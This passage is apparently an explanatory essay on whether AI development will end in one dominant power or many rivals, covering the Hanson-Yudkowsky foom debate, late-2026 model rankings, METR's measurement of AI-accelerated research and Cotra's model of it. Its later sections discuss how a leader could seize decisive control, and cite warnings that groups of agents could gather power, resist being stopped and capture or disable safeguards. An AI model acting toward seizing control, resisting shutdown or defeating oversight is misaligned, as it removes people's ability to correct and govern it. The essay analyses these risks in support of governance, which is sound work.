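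### Who gains from a more varied world?

Even if a varied world discovers more, the most varied world won't necessarily prevail. Each rival in a multipolar world is also a single owner with limited variety, and to gain power it has to outperform each of the other rivals, not all of them combined.

Suppose five firms each make 20 useful discoveries a year, with no overlap. Four of them then merge, and the loss of variety cuts their combined output from 80 to 50. Total output falls from 100 discoveries a year to 70.

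| How many discoveries a firm can use each year | Before the merger | Merged firm | Remaining firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms keep discoveries secret | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Discoveries become public at once | 100 | 70 | 70 |

If firms keep their discoveries secret, the merged firm pulls ahead even though the merger made the world less inventive. It gains no advantage if every discovery becomes public at once. So the value of diversity for discovery is a reason to expect power to stay divided among many AIs only if discoveries spread quickly to rivals.

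Whether they would spread was a central question in a long dispute between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the dispute took place mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the two debated again in person in June 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in which an AI improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve further, and soon surpasses everyone else. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected the jump to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He also expected it to be local, happening to one AI rather than to the whole economy.

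Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this view as one in which many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps others make the next. Gears led to steam engines, and steam engines led to railways. Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected posts begin with Hanson asking whether to fund "UberTool", an imaginary company that keeps using its tools to make better tools. If most of the useful improvements come from other firms, such a company can't get far ahead by itself.

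The two disagreed mainly about where an AI project's improvements come from. If they come mostly from inside the project, the leader can pull away no matter how varied the rest of the world is. If they come from thousands of other projects, the leader has to keep trading or copying, and its rivals can do the same. Neither view depends on how varied the leader's own searches are. A self-improving AI could keep a large archive and run many lines of search, and its rise would still be the local jump Yudkowsky described.

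### The race in late 2026

For now, several companies have models of similar capability. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in the top two places.

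The leading models also have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a different set of professional tasks but also found it weak at software engineering.

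Other developers are catching up after a delay. In cybersecurity, the best model that anyone can download scores about as well as the top restricted models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. That looks like the widely shared growth Hanson expected, although it doesn't show how much of the catching up comes from copying rather than independent work.

There are also signs of the process Yudkowsky described, though it is much slower than "weeks or hours". For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing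 power doesn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The figure may be lower because some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. But public rankings may hide a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only if we count models Anthropic hasn't released.

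Secrecy already limits what rivals can learn. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. Companies still learn from one another's products and published papers, so the real situation is somewhere between the two rows of the merger table.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. AI models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so that

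speed of research ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Going two to three times as fast with the same computing power requires about four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the figure may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Cotra compares this to every researcher getting ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have achieved the same.

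The formula also implies that a lead in AI labour may not be decisive. If one company has nine units of labour and its rival has four, the first does research 1.5 times as fast with equal computing power. The rival can make up the difference with 2.25 times as much computing power as the leader. If a lack of variety wasted half of the leader's labour, its research would slow by about 29%. These figures depend on Cotra's simplified model, in which a lack of variety would have to be severe to change which company wins.

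Faster progress can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, three months later. The gap between them is the progress the leader has made in the last three months. If both companies speed up tenfold and the follower stays three months behind, that gap grows to what would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The leader could become dominant if it can turn that advantage into control before the follower catches up, and if governments and its chip suppliers let it. A near-tie today therefore doesn't guarantee a multipolar takeoff.

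The timing also weakens the forecast that diversity will prevent dominance. METR measured faster progress on well-defined tasks, many of which have clear answers. A single agent or a greedy search often does well on such tasks. A company might gain a decisive lead by improving algorithms and chips that a computer can test. If it ran short of new questions decades later, that would be too late to help its rivals.

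### Would a single power stop discovering?

How likely a singleton is doesn't settle whether it would be good for discovery. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and unimaginative, as large bureaucracies often are. A machine singleton might stay in the background, guarantee security and leave everything else to its inhabitants. It could also be more patient than a company, because no competitor would punish it for funding work that took a century.

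But a singleton has reasons to limit open-ended discovery. By definition, it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A new weapon, a way to hide from surveillance or a persuasive political idea might be such a threat, and nobody can tell in advance which research will lead to one. A cautious singleton might therefore allow only research whose results it could predict, and it would lose the stepping stones whose value nobody recognizes until later. Rival states restrict dangerous research too, but each risks falling behind if it restricts too much.

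A singleton's mistakes might also last much longer. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind-control technology could be permanently stable. If it closed a promising field, no foreign laboratory could prove it wrong. We have no singleton to check these claims against, and much depends on its goals and constitution. A singleton that valued discovery and divided its powers might do better than a few rivals who spend most of their research budgets on weapons.

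A world with less discovery might be better off if the inventions it missed would have let a small group kill millions of people. Someone who prefers a single dominant AI for this reason can accept that it would discover less.

### Would many rivals be safer?

Suppose each AI power has a 10% chance of going badly wrong. With one power, the chance of disaster is 10%. With ten independent powers, it rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if one failure is enough to ruin everyone. It falls to one in ten billion if the others can contain a failure, so that disaster happens only when all ten fail. If all ten run copies of the same model and always fail together, the chance is 10% in both cases. A race between rivals could also push each one's chance of failure above 10%.

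Bostrom says a singleton could prevent arms races and stop competing groups from burning up the resources of space in a rush to colonize it. But he acknowledges that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilization, rather than only part of one as a bad state does.

Small experiments suggest that competing AI agents don't automatically restrain themselves. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five simulated firms run by AI agents sold the same product for 365 days, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. The agents often failed to keep prices high enough to stay in business. But none of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and special training made other agents more stable. A simulated price war is very different from a global catastrophe, and customers usually like low prices, but the same pressure could lead firms to cut spending on safety. Tomašev and colleagues note that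 safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, which would put careful firms at a disadvantage.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are mainly concerned with a different danger, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might emerge from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that it will arrive as one model. In a network, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assign the work. Together they could produce a financial report that none could produce alone. With enough skills and connections, such a network might become what Tomašev and colleagues call a "patchwork AGI".

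A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing, because developers test individual models and there may be no single moment of arrival. Responsibility would also be hard to assign when thousands of agents each contributed to a harm. Control might not stay spread across many agents, either. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one group of agents could gather enough power to outcompete the rest and resist attempts to stop it. They recommend limits on how much computing power and influence any one group can acquire.

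They also see an advantage in having many agents. Regulators can watch agents trade and exchange messages, whereas they can't easily read a single model's thoughts. They could require every agent to have a registered owner, record all transactions, and halt activity automatically when it speeds up suspiciously. This might make a network easier to govern than one powerful mind, but many of the tools this proposal needs don't exist yet.

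Evans and colleagues likewise want AI systems to check one another. A labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could review the risk assessments another branch of government relies on. The auditor has to catch what the audited system misses, so a copy of the same model would be a poor choice. This variety protects people from errors and abuse. That is a different benefit from finding new ideas, and it may be a stronger reason to want several powers.

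Any such scheme needs somebody to enforce its rules. Tomašev and colleagues accept that markets for AI agents would need some central machinery, and they warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture it and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. The machinery must be strong enough that the rivals can't ignore it, but if it can overrule all of them, whoever controls it is close to being a singleton.
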